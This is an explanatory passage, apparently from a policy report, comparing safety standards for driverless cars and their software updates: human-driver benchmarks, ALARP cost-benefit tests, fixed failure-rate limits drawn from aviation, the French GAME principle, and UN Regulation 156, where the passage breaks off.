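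WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, voted for the new rules in June 2026, but Regulation 185 is not yet law. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) told the treaty's members that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It would then enter into force on the day of its adoption, at the end of January 2027. UN News had reported in June that it would enter into force in about a month. With the 54 parties the treaty had in 2020, 11 objections would stop the regulation. That looks unlikely, since the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom all support it.

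Neither clause explains how to compare a machine with a competent and careful driver. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed adding an explanation to the accompanying guidance, and UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises it. Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, with allowance for national differences. They may use a reference driver, meaning a model of human drivers or data about them, or assess the system's behaviour. A fuller version of the wording in the same document adds that they may combine approaches and that no single approach is presumed better.

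This flexibility suits a technology that companies build in very different ways, but it makes results hard to compare. One maker might show that its car brakes sooner than a model driver, and another that its car would satisfy an examiner. Both could meet the clause without anyone knowing which car was safer. If a maker changed its method between versions, it would also be harder to see whether the system had improved.

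### Turning a reference driver into a test

An older rule, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), shows how a reference driver works in practice. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation uses a simulated competent and careful human driver to decide which collisions are preventable. If the simulated driver would avoid the crash, the system must avoid it too.

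Take a car travelling at 60 km/h when a van ahead in the next lane, doing 40 km/h, starts to pull in front of it. The car is closing on the van at 20 km/h, or about 5.6 metres per second. In one of the regulation's two driver models, the clock starts when the van has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. If the van keeps its speed, the simulated driver uses up the gap as follows:

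| What the simulated driver does | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Judges that the van is cutting in | 0.4 s | 2.2 m |
| Reacts, before braking starts | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Brakes harder and harder, up to 0.774 g | 0.6 s | 2.9 m |
| Brakes fully until the speeds match | 0.4 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.2 s | 10.0 m |

If the gap is more than 10 metres when timing starts, the simulated driver avoids the van, so the system must avoid it too. If the gap is 8 metres, the simulated driver hits the van and the crash counts as unpreventable. According to the regulation, an automated system may be able to avoid some of these crashes, but it does not have to under this model.

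The assumed reaction time therefore matters a lot. A simulated driver who took 1.5 seconds to start braking, instead of 1.15, would need a gap of about 12 metres, so more crashes would count as unpreventable and a worse system could pass. In the other model, the driver anticipates the danger and brakes in proportion to it, at up to 6 metres per second squared. The two models can give different results for the same cut-in, and the regulation allows guidance from either.

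The main text also sets a direct minimum for cut-ins. It applies when the van's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, provided that the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The 6 is the assumed braking, in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 allows for delay. In the example the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 metres. An engineer can check this on a track or in a simulator, with no crash statistics at all.

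Formulas like these cover only a few situations. For the rest, some authorities look to driving examiners. According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW is considering a benchmark for lane-keeping systems based on a driver good enough to enter the national training programme for examiners, a standard well above that of someone who has just passed a driving test. British agencies have adapted their own examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles, initially for use in commercial pilot schemes.

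### Testing each new version

Behavioural tests are better than crash rates for assessing updates. A maker can run a new version through thousands of simulated cut-ins before release and compare the results with those of the old version, so the regulator doesn't have to wait for anyone to be hurt. The simulated driver stays the same, so a change in the score reflects a change in the software, as long as the simulator hasn't changed either. Software for one of Regulation 157's driver models is openly available, so outsiders can repeat that part of the work.

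What the tests cannot provide is a failure rate. For that, the maker would need to know how often each situation occurs on real roads and how often the system fails in it, including situations that nobody thought to test. In this invented example, an update halves the system's crashes in cut-ins but makes it worse at handling some rare obstacle that the tests leave out:

| Crashes per billion km | Old version | New version |
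|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins (tested) | 100 | 50 |
| Rare obstacle (not tested) | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 110 | 150 |

The new version gets better test results but crashes 36% more often. Adding the obstacle to the tests would solve this problem, but someone would have to notice it first. Mobileye checked its formulas against 37 scenarios that summarised 99.4% of the crashes in an American database. The Law Commissions found that the analysis still left out scenarios specific to bicycles and motorcycles, as well as collisions with stationary objects.

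The Department for Transport reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. This inference is fairly sound for people. An examiner sees a small sample of someone's driving but can assume a great deal about the rest. A learner who handles junctions well will also know not to drive over a person lying in the road, even though the driving test doesn't cover it. The Law Commissions gave a person lying in the road as an example of something a lane-keeping system might get wrong. They also doubted whether a machine would slow down for excited children on one side of a street and an ice cream van on the other.

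Test results are even weaker evidence of how a car will drive outside the tests when its software keeps learning. Retraining can improve one skill and damage another that seems unrelated, so a version that passed every test may not show how the next one will behave in other situations. A maker may also raise its scores by training the software on the test scenarios, without making the car better at handling unfamiliar situations. Regulators can reduce this risk by keeping some scenarios secret and changing them regularly, although changing them makes versions harder to compare.

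Once the cars are in service, an investigator can also use the standard to judge a particular crash, by asking whether a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. The investigator can often answer this without statistics. Unlike a human driver's mistake, the car's failure may reveal a weakness shared by every car running the same version, so a single crash can justify an urgent correction even when the fleet's overall record is good. The investigator still needs to know which version was driving and whether later versions have the same fault.

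For a system that learns continuously, the tests would have to run before each change took effect. That might be feasible if a whole fleet changed together once a night. If every car learned separately, each would need its own tests, and the results would be out of date as soon as the car learned something new. Regulation 157 requires manufacturers that use continuous learning algorithms to document the data processing, but this documentation cannot show whether the next version of the system will still brake for a van.

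## As low as reasonably practicable

A driverless car can be as safe as a careful human driver even though its maker could prevent half of its remaining crashes with a month's work. A standard based on human driving does not require that work, but ALARP does. The maker must keep looking for ways to reduce the risk and adopt each one unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

The Law Commissions call "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) the most commonly used safety standard in British industry. It derives from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". In 2020 the commissions proposed applying it to automated vehicles in addition to any comparison with human drivers. It plays little part in regulating cars today. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace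 safety regulator, leaves roadworthiness to the police and generally does not intervene where more specific road traffic law applies. Working out what ALARP would mean for a driverless car therefore requires extrapolating from its use in mines, chemical works and railways.

### From a coal mine to three bands

The classic definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road (an underground passage) secure. An owner who broke this duty could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to comply, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr. Lord Justice Asquith imagined a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble needed to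 avert it on the other. The owner had a defence only if there was "a gross disproportion between them".

Judges have since read the test in different ways. In 1954 Lord Reid held that employers must take any practicable precaution unless it would be unreasonable in all the circumstances, and that courts should not lightly call a precaution unreasonable when lives are at stake. The Law Commissions concluded from this and later cases that employers must err on the side of caution but need not take disproportionate steps. HSE takes a stricter line, and its paper *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells inspectors of hazardous installations that the disproportion "must always be gross".

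The three bands of risk came later, from the nuclear industry. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who tolerate a risk put up with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and want it reduced further where possible, while people who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it is. HSE extended the scheme to other industries in 2001 with *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

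The table combines the limits commonly given for members of the public with the duties in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards.

| Band | Yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the two limits | Show that the risk is ALARP in this particular case |
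| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Follow relevant, up-to-date standards and good practice |

When HSE wrote its nuclear document, 1 in 10,000 was also roughly a British person's yearly risk of dying in traffic. The roads have since become much safer. TRL (2026), a transport research company, reports 1,538 road deaths in Great Britain in 2025, or about 1 for every 44,000 people. The upper limit of 1 in 10,000 is now more than four times the yearly risk of dying in traffic.

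For someone who rides 15,000 km a year, an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to about 6.7 deaths per billion kilometres, and 1 in a million to about 0.07, assuming everyone killed is a passenger. TRL's figure of four deaths per billion vehicle miles is about 2.5 per billion kilometres, well inside the middle band. A car would have to be nearly 40 times as safe to be broadly acceptable. Almost any driverless car a British regulator might license would therefore fall in the band where its maker must show that the risk is ALARP.

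### The test applied to one piece of software

Suppose a maker's fleet drives 1 billion kilometres a year and causes 2.5 deaths. An engineer proposes a second, independent program that looks only for people in the road and brakes if the main software has missed one. It would run on the existing hardware, cost £8 million to develop and test, and prevent 8% of the deaths, which is 0.2 a year, or one over five years.

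To compare this with the cost, the maker needs a monetary value for a prevented death. HSE's guidance for inspectors uses about £1 million, but that figure is old, and HSE raises the value as national income per head grows. The UK government publishes a value for road casualties, and RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, recently updated its own, according to its *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*. This example uses a round £2 million.

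UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline operators' draft summary of HSE's views, gives the test as a formula. A maker may reject a measure if

costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor.

Here the costs are £8 million and the benefits £2 million, so the ratio is 4. HSE has no fixed rule for the disproportion factor, but some of its inspectors start from figures it gave to the Sizewell inquiry.

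| Who bears the risk | Factor | Most the maker must spend | Must it add the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, at low risk | 2 | £4 million | No |
| Workers | 3 | £6 million | No |
| The public, at high risk | 10 | £20 million | Yes |

A passenger who rides 15,000 km a year in these cars has a yearly risk of death of up to 1 in 27,000, which is within the middle band. HSE's inspectors use a factor of at least 10 at the top of that band, at least 1 or 2 near the bottom, and professional judgement in between. One inspector might reasonably choose a factor of 3 and another a factor of 5, and they would reach opposite decisions about the same program.

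In this example, which harms are counted matters even more than the factor. TRL's figures imply about 18 serious injuries for every road death. If the program prevented injuries in the same proportion, and each counted as a tenth of a death, its benefit would rise to £5.6 million and the ratio of cost to benefit would fall to 1.4. HSE tells inspectors that a measure with a ratio this low must normally go ahead, even when the risk is already close to broadly acceptable.

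Fleet size also matters, because software costs about the same to develop for a thousand cars as for a million. If the fleet drove five times as far, the program would prevent five times as many deaths. The ratio of cost to benefit would fall from 4 to 0.8, even without counting injuries, and the maker would have to add the program. A limit on deaths per kilometre does not change with fleet size.

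### Why being safer than people is not enough

Supporters of ALARP think that a maker who can cheaply prevent a death should do so, whatever human drivers would have done. Simon Burton, the Bosch engineer, makes this argument in his University of York article, writing that comparing a car with accident statistics may not be sufficient if good engineering practice could make it much safer than the average driver. The car in his example, which tends to misclassify road workers, could easily have a positive risk balance, but ALARP requires the maker to fix the fault if retraining the software would do so for a modest sum.

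A maker cannot choose the cheaper of two options if the safer one is reasonably practicable. A carmaker that had developed better emergency braking software would struggle to justify selling it as an optional extra if every car could run it.

Used alone, ALARP can be a weaker test than a comparison with people. A car that caused 6 deaths per billion kilometres would be more than twice as dangerous as British traffic, but its risk would still fall just inside the middle band. If every improvement were extremely expensive, its maker could argue that the risk was ALARP. This is a good reason to combine the two tests, as the Law Commissions proposed.

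Some people object to weighing lives against money at all. One answer, from the UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance*, is that openly stated values make decisions more consistent. Officials already decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, and without a common value they may spend heavily on one danger and neglect another. The disproportion factor also favours safety in the comparison. This doesn't fully answer people who think a company should never profit from leaving a known danger in place, but they would need another way to decide when a maker may stop reducing risk.

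A more practical difficulty is that the maker supplies most of the figures. HSE accepts that estimates of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the second program might prevent anything from 0.06 to 0.6 deaths a year, its ratio of cost to benefit could range from 13 to 1.3. The program would not be required at a ratio of 13, even with a disproportion factor of 10, but it would be required at 1.3 with a factor of only 2.

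HSE tries to limit this freedom. It expects makers to use cautious estimates and realistic costs, and to test how much the answer changes when the assumptions do. It does not allow a cost-benefit analysis to be the only argument, or to undermine established good practice. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that inspectors can settle the great majority of cases by looking at good practice that the industry has already agreed. There is still little agreed good practice for driverless cars, but it should grow, because once one company runs a second pedestrian detector, its competitors will have to explain why they don't.

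Outsiders may still find the decisions hard to check. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025), from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), found that most rail companies tested whether measures were reasonably practicable, but not consistently. ORR does not routinely scrutinise those decisions and relies more on inspections, investigations and safety data. A year later, ORR reported better guidance and tools. Britain's railways have one of the best safety records in Europe, so light scrutiny of individual decisions is compatible with good results. But rail companies work from long-established standards, which makers of driverless cars do not yet have.

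The Law Commissions were most worried about criminal liability. In 2018 Australia's National Transport Commission had suggested a general duty on makers to ensure safety so far as reasonably practicable. The Law Commissions thought this duty too vague, and feared that juries facing a tragic death might convict a company for a crash that was an inevitable result of putting cars on the road. In principle a crash does not prove a breach, since the duty is to take reasonably practicable precautions, but a company could still find it hard to know in advance which precautions a jury would expect.

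### "As far as possible" for medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sets a different limit on risk reduction. Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as reducing them without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio, and the definition does not mention cost.

Suppose the £8 million program double-checked the results of a diagnostic program and would prevent one death from a missed cancer. Under ALARP with a factor of 2, the manufacturer could refuse to add it because of its cost. Under the EU rule, the manufacturer would need another reason, such as harm to patients. If the check also sent thousands of healthy people for biopsies, it might do more harm than good, and the manufacturer could properly leave it out.

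The difference is probably smaller in practice, because the regulation also requires manufacturers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which depends partly on what companies can afford to make and hospitals can afford to buy. Still, a manufacturer cannot openly cite expense as a reason to leave a known, avoidable risk in place. This could become very demanding for software that improves with every retraining, because there is nearly always another improvement to make. The duty continues after approval, since the regulation treats risk management as a continuous process over the device's whole life.

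### When a safer version makes the old one unacceptable

ALARP is also a continuing duty, so HSE expects companies to keep their risks under review, because new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable. HSE makes some allowance for existing plant, since a safeguard that is cheap to design into a new factory may be very expensive to add to an old one.

Software makers can rarely use that excuse. Suppose a new version would prevent one death a year across a fleet, and checking it on the older cars and sending it out would cost £100,000. The first-year benefit is £2 million, or 20 times the cost. Once the maker has good evidence of this, it can no longer claim that the risk of the old version is ALARP, even though the old version drives as it did before. A regulator would presumably allow time for installation, but not years.

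The answer changes if the new version needs new hardware. Fitting better sensors to 4,000 cars at £10,000 each would cost £40 million. If the cars had five years of service left, the upgrade would prevent five deaths, a benefit valued at £10 million, so the cost would be four times the benefit. As with the pedestrian program, the decision would depend on the disproportion factor. If the upgrade were not required, old and new cars could lawfully run side by side with different levels of risk.

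ALARP also makes it hard to justify an update that increases risk. A maker that released a more dangerous version, even one still safer than human drivers, would have to explain why it did not keep the old one, since doing so would cost almost nothing. HSE allows companies to relax safety measures only in exceptional cases, such as when new evidence shows that a substance is much less toxic than people thought.

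Frequent updates can weaken the duty in another way. The case for the £8 million program assumed five years of use. If the maker expected to replace the system after one year, the program would prevent only 0.2 deaths, and the ratio would rise from 4 to 20. A maker could reject the same safeguard every year because it always expected to replace the system within a year. To prevent this, a regulator could ask whether later versions could reuse the safeguard and, if so, count its benefits in those versions too.

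### The risk of the update itself

An update can introduce faults as well as remove them, so the maker has to subtract the harm it may do from its benefit. HSE already does something similar when a safety measure moves risk from one group to another. It sets the added risk against the benefit.

Suppose an update has a 95% chance of being sound and preventing one death over the next year, and a 5% chance of having a serious fault that would kill ten people before the maker withdrew it. On average, the update prevents 0.95 deaths and causes 0.5, for a net of 0.45 deaths prevented.

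Now suppose the maker sends the update to 5% of the cars for a month before releasing it to the rest. If the update is sound, the delay means it prevents about 0.08 fewer deaths. If it is faulty, it kills 0.5 people on average instead of ten. The net gain nearly doubles, to about 0.85. Releasing the update in stages has little downside, so ALARP would seem to require that too. The calculation assumes that the maker would notice the fault within the month, which is doubtful if it appears only in rare situations.

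With continuous learning, the maker has to justify a policy of letting the cars change. The obvious alternative is to freeze them. HSE wants companies to compare all their options with the same baseline case, so the maker would need to keep a frozen version and keep testing the learning cars against it. If each car learned separately, the maker would also have reason under ALARP to copy a useful lesson from one car to all the others, since copying is cheap, although this would spread any mistake just as quickly.

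The burden of proof may be the hardest part to adapt. Under the 1974 Act, a company accused of a breach must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. If a car killed someone, the maker would have to justify having recently updated the software or having kept the old version, and there may be too little evidence to justify either decision.

When uncertainties are large, HSE usually advises adopting any measure that looks reasonable. This works well for a guard rail, which seldom makes anything worse, but a software update may change how the car drives in every situation, so caution could justify either installing it or waiting. For makers to be able to apply ALARP, the regulator would have to decide beforehand how much evidence justifies switching to the new version, and how long a maker may keep the old one while collecting that evidence.

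## A fixed maximum failure rate

Under a fixed maximum failure rate, the regulator publishes one number, such as 1 death per 10 million hours of operation, and refuses any system that exceeds it, regardless of who made it or how much further improvements would cost. This leaves less room for disagreement than ALARP, under which two inspectors can examine the same car and reach different conclusions about whether its maker has done enough.

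A fixed limit also does not depend on how well people perform, so nobody has to establish a human baseline first. The regulator publicly decides how much harm is tolerable, and passengers in a country with dangerous roads get the same protection as passengers anywhere else.

This independence can lead to more deaths. At an average of 40 km/h, the American rate of 8.4 deaths per billion kilometres is about 3.4 deaths per 10 million hours. A robotaxi fleet that caused 2 deaths in that time would exceed a limit of 1, even though it would kill 40% fewer people than the drivers it replaced. A regulator who keeps it off the road needs a good reason for choosing a limit of 1 rather than 2.

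### One-twentieth of a child's risk

Railway engineers have a test called minimum endogenous mortality, which starts from the death rate of the healthiest age group. In developed countries these are children between about 5 and 15, and engineers usually put their death rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system may add at most 5% of that to anyone's yearly risk:

0.0002 × 0.05 = 0.00001, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

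The 5% limit leaves room for risk from other technologies. Someone who used twenty systems, each exactly at its limit, would take on as much extra risk as the child already faces from all causes.

This test is appealing because its limit does not loosen when people drive badly. But a child's chance of dying is a poor guide to how much danger an adult should accept from a tram, and the 5% is a judgement, even if the starting point looks scientific. The limit is also less fixed than it seems, because it would tighten if children's death rate fell and someone recalculated it.

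It does protect people who are exposed for longer, which is one clear advantage over an hourly rate. The table shows the highest risk that each of three people could face in vehicles that cause 1 death per 10 million hours.

| Person | Hours a year on board | Highest yearly risk of death | Compared with the limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional passenger | 50 | 0.5 in 100,000 | Half |
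| Commuter | 300 | 3 in 100,000 | 3 times |
| Attendant on a driverless bus | 1,500 | 15 in 100,000 | 15 times |

These are upper limits, but the same hourly rate could satisfy the railway test for one person and fail it badly for another. Sykora et al. (2018) argue that most people spend so little time on or near railway structures such as bridges that limits on individual risk matter less than limits on risk to groups, except perhaps for the most exposed workers. Robotaxis are different, because someone who lives on a busy street may be near them for hours a day without ever riding in one.

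### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is probably the most famous fixed maximum failure rate, and it is easy to misread. *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance for aircraft designers, explains its origin. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and about 10% of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, so all system faults together could cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours.

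Designers could not check that total until they had analysed every system on the aircraft. They therefore divided it up in advance. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, they assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and gave each an equal share:

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion.

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years will fly 75 million hours. Over those hours, a single failure condition at the limit would occur 0.075 times on average, but 100 such conditions would cause an average of 7.5 catastrophes.

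A limit of 1 death per 10 million hours for cars is closer to aviation's total for all systems, which is 1 accident per 10 million hours, so aviation should not be read as 100 times stricter. Even this comparison is inexact, because aviation's total counts accidents rather than deaths, and one accident might kill 200 people. The total also leaves out accidents that faulty systems did not cause.

The limits for less serious failures are looser. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, gives the full scale in the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*:

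| Failure | Example of its effect | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress or injuries among passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious injury or death for a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The FAA does not let designers rely on calculated failure rates alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. A calculated rate below one in a billion is also not enough if experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen. The figures have stayed the same since the Concorde programme because the FAA believes that aircraft designed with this combination of methods have remained acceptably safe.

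### The footnote in the EU rules

In the EU, point 7.1.1 of Annex II requires manufacturers of driverless vehicles to define their own acceptance criteria. In a footnote, the European Commission offers the example of an "indicative aggregated acceptance criteria" of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or 1 per 10 million hours, which "could be considered for market introduction". Manufacturers may use other measures and methods.

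So the number is a suggestion, and exceeding it would not by itself be grounds for refusing approval. It stayed the same in March 2026, when the European Commission amended other parts of the rules but not Annex II or its footnote.

According to the footnote, the figure is based on current crash data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU, but the footnote does not show the calculation. Ciuffo and colleagues add that the figure counts the deaths of all road users involved in a crash, per hour that the vehicle operates. As a rough check, at an average speed of 40 km/h the figure amounts to 2.5 deaths per billion kilometres, about the same as TRL's rate for British traffic.

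If 40 km/h is roughly right, a machine that meets the footnote's standard would match ordinary human driving in a country with fairly safe roads. That standard is a fixed human baseline, calculated once from data that include drunk drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that the aggregate data do not separate competent and careful drivers from the rest, or describe any particular service or place, and suggest that manufacturers could set themselves a more ambitious target to compensate.

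### From a number to a braking requirement

Engineers cannot do much with a limit of "1 death per 10 million hours" until it is turned into requirements for the parts of the system. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) sets out a way to do this. STRMTG is the French government's technical service for ski lifts, metros, trams and now automated road transport.

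The engineers begin with national crash data and set separate targets for fatal and non-fatal collisions. They should allow a safety margin and take a careful professional driver as their reference. They then subtract the share of crashes that they cannot sensibly treat with probabilities, such as those due to mechanical breakdowns, poor maintenance or another driver running into a stationary vehicle. Experts estimate this share at first and check it later against experience. The remainder is a budget for dangerous situations, which has to satisfy

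sum of (rate of each situation × chance that it leads to a fatal collision) ≤ target.

If the target is 1 fatal collision per 10 million hours and the experts set aside 40%, that leaves a budget of 0.6 per 10 million hours. The engineers might give a tenth of that, 0.06, to cases where the vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian. If one such failure in 500 kills someone, because usually nobody is in the way or the pedestrian jumps clear, the braking can fail at most about once in 330,000 hours. On a route past a school, where one failure in 50 might be fatal, the limit would be about once in 3.3 million hours, so the same software could pass on one route and fail on the other.

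### Broken parts and bad judgement

The last step is to divide each allowance between electronic faults and what engineers call functional insufficiencies. In a functional insufficiency, every part works as designed but the system still misjudges the situation, for instance by mistaking a child in a costume for a litter bin. Engineers can measure a sensor's failure rate by running thousands of sensors until some break. A misjudgement has no such inherent rate. The software may repeat it whenever it encounters the same scene, so its frequency depends on how often that scene occurs on the streets.

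STRMTG uses the term "rate" of functional insufficiency only for convenience. It expects more thorough analysis and testing as the permitted rate falls. For ordinary software faults, it relies on requirements for how the developer organises the work. The FAA similarly applies numerical limits only to hazards that engineers can control statistically. For design errors in complex systems, it accepts a planned programme of checks throughout development, because nobody could test every state the system might enter.

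Fixed limits became workable in aviation because engineers could add up the known failure rates of parts. That method has a serious limitation for driverless cars and diagnostic programs, because it doesn't count misjudgements, which are often their most worrying failures. A fixed limit still makes sense for a whole car, since a death rate per hour includes deaths from misjudgement.

Shared faults are also a problem. If each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If 1% of the failures have a common cause, such as a bug in software that both computers run, the computers will fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 1,000 times as often. The FAA therefore treats failures as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent.

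The same thing can happen across a fleet, and an annual rate will not reveal it. A fleet of 20,000 cars, each driven ten hours a day, could cause seven deaths a year and stay within the EU's example figure. If a bad update killed seven people in one morning and there were no other deaths that year, the fleet would still be within the limit.

No regulator appears to have set a maximum failure rate for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models that run chatbots. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training to help determine which models face extra duties, but this threshold does not limit how often a model may cause harm. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers define their own levels of acceptable risk. A single rate would be hard to set because the same model may help with homework in one conversation and give medical advice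 in the next.

### At least as good as the system it replaces

A French safety rule for metros and trams can become stricter without anyone setting a new numerical limit. A 2017 decree, quoted in STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), requires a new or modified system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one, or as comparable systems elsewhere. The comparison covers passengers, staff and third parties, and must take account of improvements in good practice.

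If a tram line has 10 serious accidents per million journeys and its replacement has 7, the system after that must have no more than 7. A fixed limit of 10 would have allowed the rate to rise back to 10. A replacement that only matches its predecessor does not tighten the requirement, but better technical standards may still do so.

STRMTG does not let operators claim credit for people who switch from cars to the new tram. Under positive risk balance, the car crashes avoided this way would be the main argument for approval. The French objection is that a tram would then only need to be safer than road traffic, and the safety of public transport would gradually fall towards that of cars. Operators also may not offset a higher risk of derailment or fire with fewer accidents involving individual pedestrians.

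Accidents on metros and trams are rare, so a strict comparison of accident counts would partly reflect chance. If a line had no deaths in ten years, a single death would make its successor fail the comparison. STRMTG considers purely numerical proof unsuitable for a whole transport system. Where engineers use an existing system as their reference, they instead list every difference between it and the new system and justify each one.

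The EU does use accident counts for entire national railways, where there are more data. The European Union Agency for Railways (2023) compared figures for 2017 to 2021 with each country's reference values and found a possible deterioration in Czechia, Germany, Portugal and Slovakia. A target like this can keep working for decades while operators replace the trains, but because it applies to the whole railway, it would not show which new train caused a deterioration.

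### When the software changes

A fixed limit stays the same after every update, even for a fleet that learns continuously. The regulator does not have to recalculate how well people drive or decide which earlier version to compare against. Manufacturers know years ahead what they have to achieve.

The evidence that a system meets the limit is less durable than the limit itself. The FAA defines an average failure rate over the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type, which makes sense if the type stays much the same. Retraining a car's software can also invalidate the French budget. A new pedestrian detector may change what the planning software does with its output, so the engineers would have to check the whole budget again rather than replace one figure.

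A regulator could use records required by EU rules to separate a new software version's crashes from those of its predecessor. The European Commission requires the vehicle to record which software was present at each logged event, such as a collision. Manufacturers must also report every year and show that performance in service is consistent with what they demonstrated before the vehicle went on sale.

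Like positive risk balance, a fixed limit lets a worse version replace a better one as long as both pass. The French rule, which now applies to automated road transport, ought to prevent this, but STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) requires a reference system to have at least two years in service with a good record. If a shuttle's maker updates the software every two months, the shuttle will have had twelve versions in that time, none with a two-year record of its own. The rule would work only if the assessor treated all twelve versions as the same system, and learning makes it doubtful that they are.

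### Limits that tighten over time

Ciuffo and colleagues, writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggest that it "may be good practice to increase the acceptance criteria over time", meaning to make them stricter. They say this just after noting that society is less willing to accept crashes by automated vehicles than by conventional ones. Following the suggestion is voluntary, and they give no timetable.

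A regulator could lower the limit by a fixed percentage each year. At 10% a year, a limit of 1 death per 10 million hours would fall to just under 0.5 after seven years. A regulator more concerned with total deaths could instead lower the limit as the fleet grows, as Junietz and colleagues do for passers-by.

Tightening the limit over time suits software that is supposed to improve, and would stop a limit based on today's drivers from becoming too lenient. But a lower failure rate takes more driving to demonstrate, and the regulator would have to decide what to do about cars already on the road. Many could meet a stricter limit with new software. Some would need better sensors, and their owners could fairly object if an approved car became unlawful after three years. Publishing the schedule of limits before the first approval would answer much of that objection, because makers could design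 for the limit that will apply in a car's last year of service.

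## Re-approving each version, or approving changes in advance

If a maker releases six versions of its driving software in a year, the regulator could examine all six, or it could examine the first along with the maker's plan for the other five. The regulator faces this choice whether it compares the system with human drivers, applies ALARP or sets a fixed maximum rate. Vehicle and aviation authorities mostly want to examine each new version that affects safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, will approve some changes in advance.

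### Test it, then freeze it

The argument for approving only frozen versions is that test results describe the software the examiner tested, so the public should get that software and no other. A maker who wants to change it can submit the new version for approval.

The usual view in GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, has been that AI software should be tested and frozen before it is deployed. GlobalAutoRegs records that at a GRVA meeting in September 2022, the expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) said makers would need to do this. In May 2023, GRVA discussed *Initial points and terms* (2023), a paper from the car suppliers' association CLEPA and the carmakers' association OICA. France's expert welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it. The ITU expert went further and advised GRVA to consider a general ban on continuous learning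 in automotive products.

The guidance that followed, UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), is milder and not binding. It recommends that updates should not significantly modify certified functions unless the maker resumes certification. GRVA drafted the text and WP.29 adopted it. GRVA had replaced "resolution" in the title with "guidance document" to reflect how mature the text was.

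"Significantly" is hard to apply to a retrained neural network. With ordinary software, an engineer can list the lines that changed. Retraining may slightly alter millions of numbers inside the network, and the car might then drive almost exactly as before or brake late in the rain. The maker has to test the new version to find out whether the change was significant.

Cars that each learn on their own are a harder case. CLEPA's expert raised them as an unresolved regulatory issue in 2021, when GRVA was discussing Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021). If regulators approved only frozen versions, each car would need a new approval every time it learned something, which would in practice amount to a ban.

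### How UN Regulation 156 works

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021 (UN, 2021), sets the procedure for vehicle software updates. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from Britain's vehicle approval authority (VCA), it has applied to all new types of car in the EU since July 2024. Since July 2026 it has also applied to every new complete car whose maker uses updates to change approved characteristics after registration.

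The authority does not inspect every update. It first certifies the maker's software update management system, meaning the maker's procedures for preparing, checking and sending out updates. VCA does this by examining the system and interviewing the people involved. The certificate lasts for up to three years. For each update, the maker must then work out:

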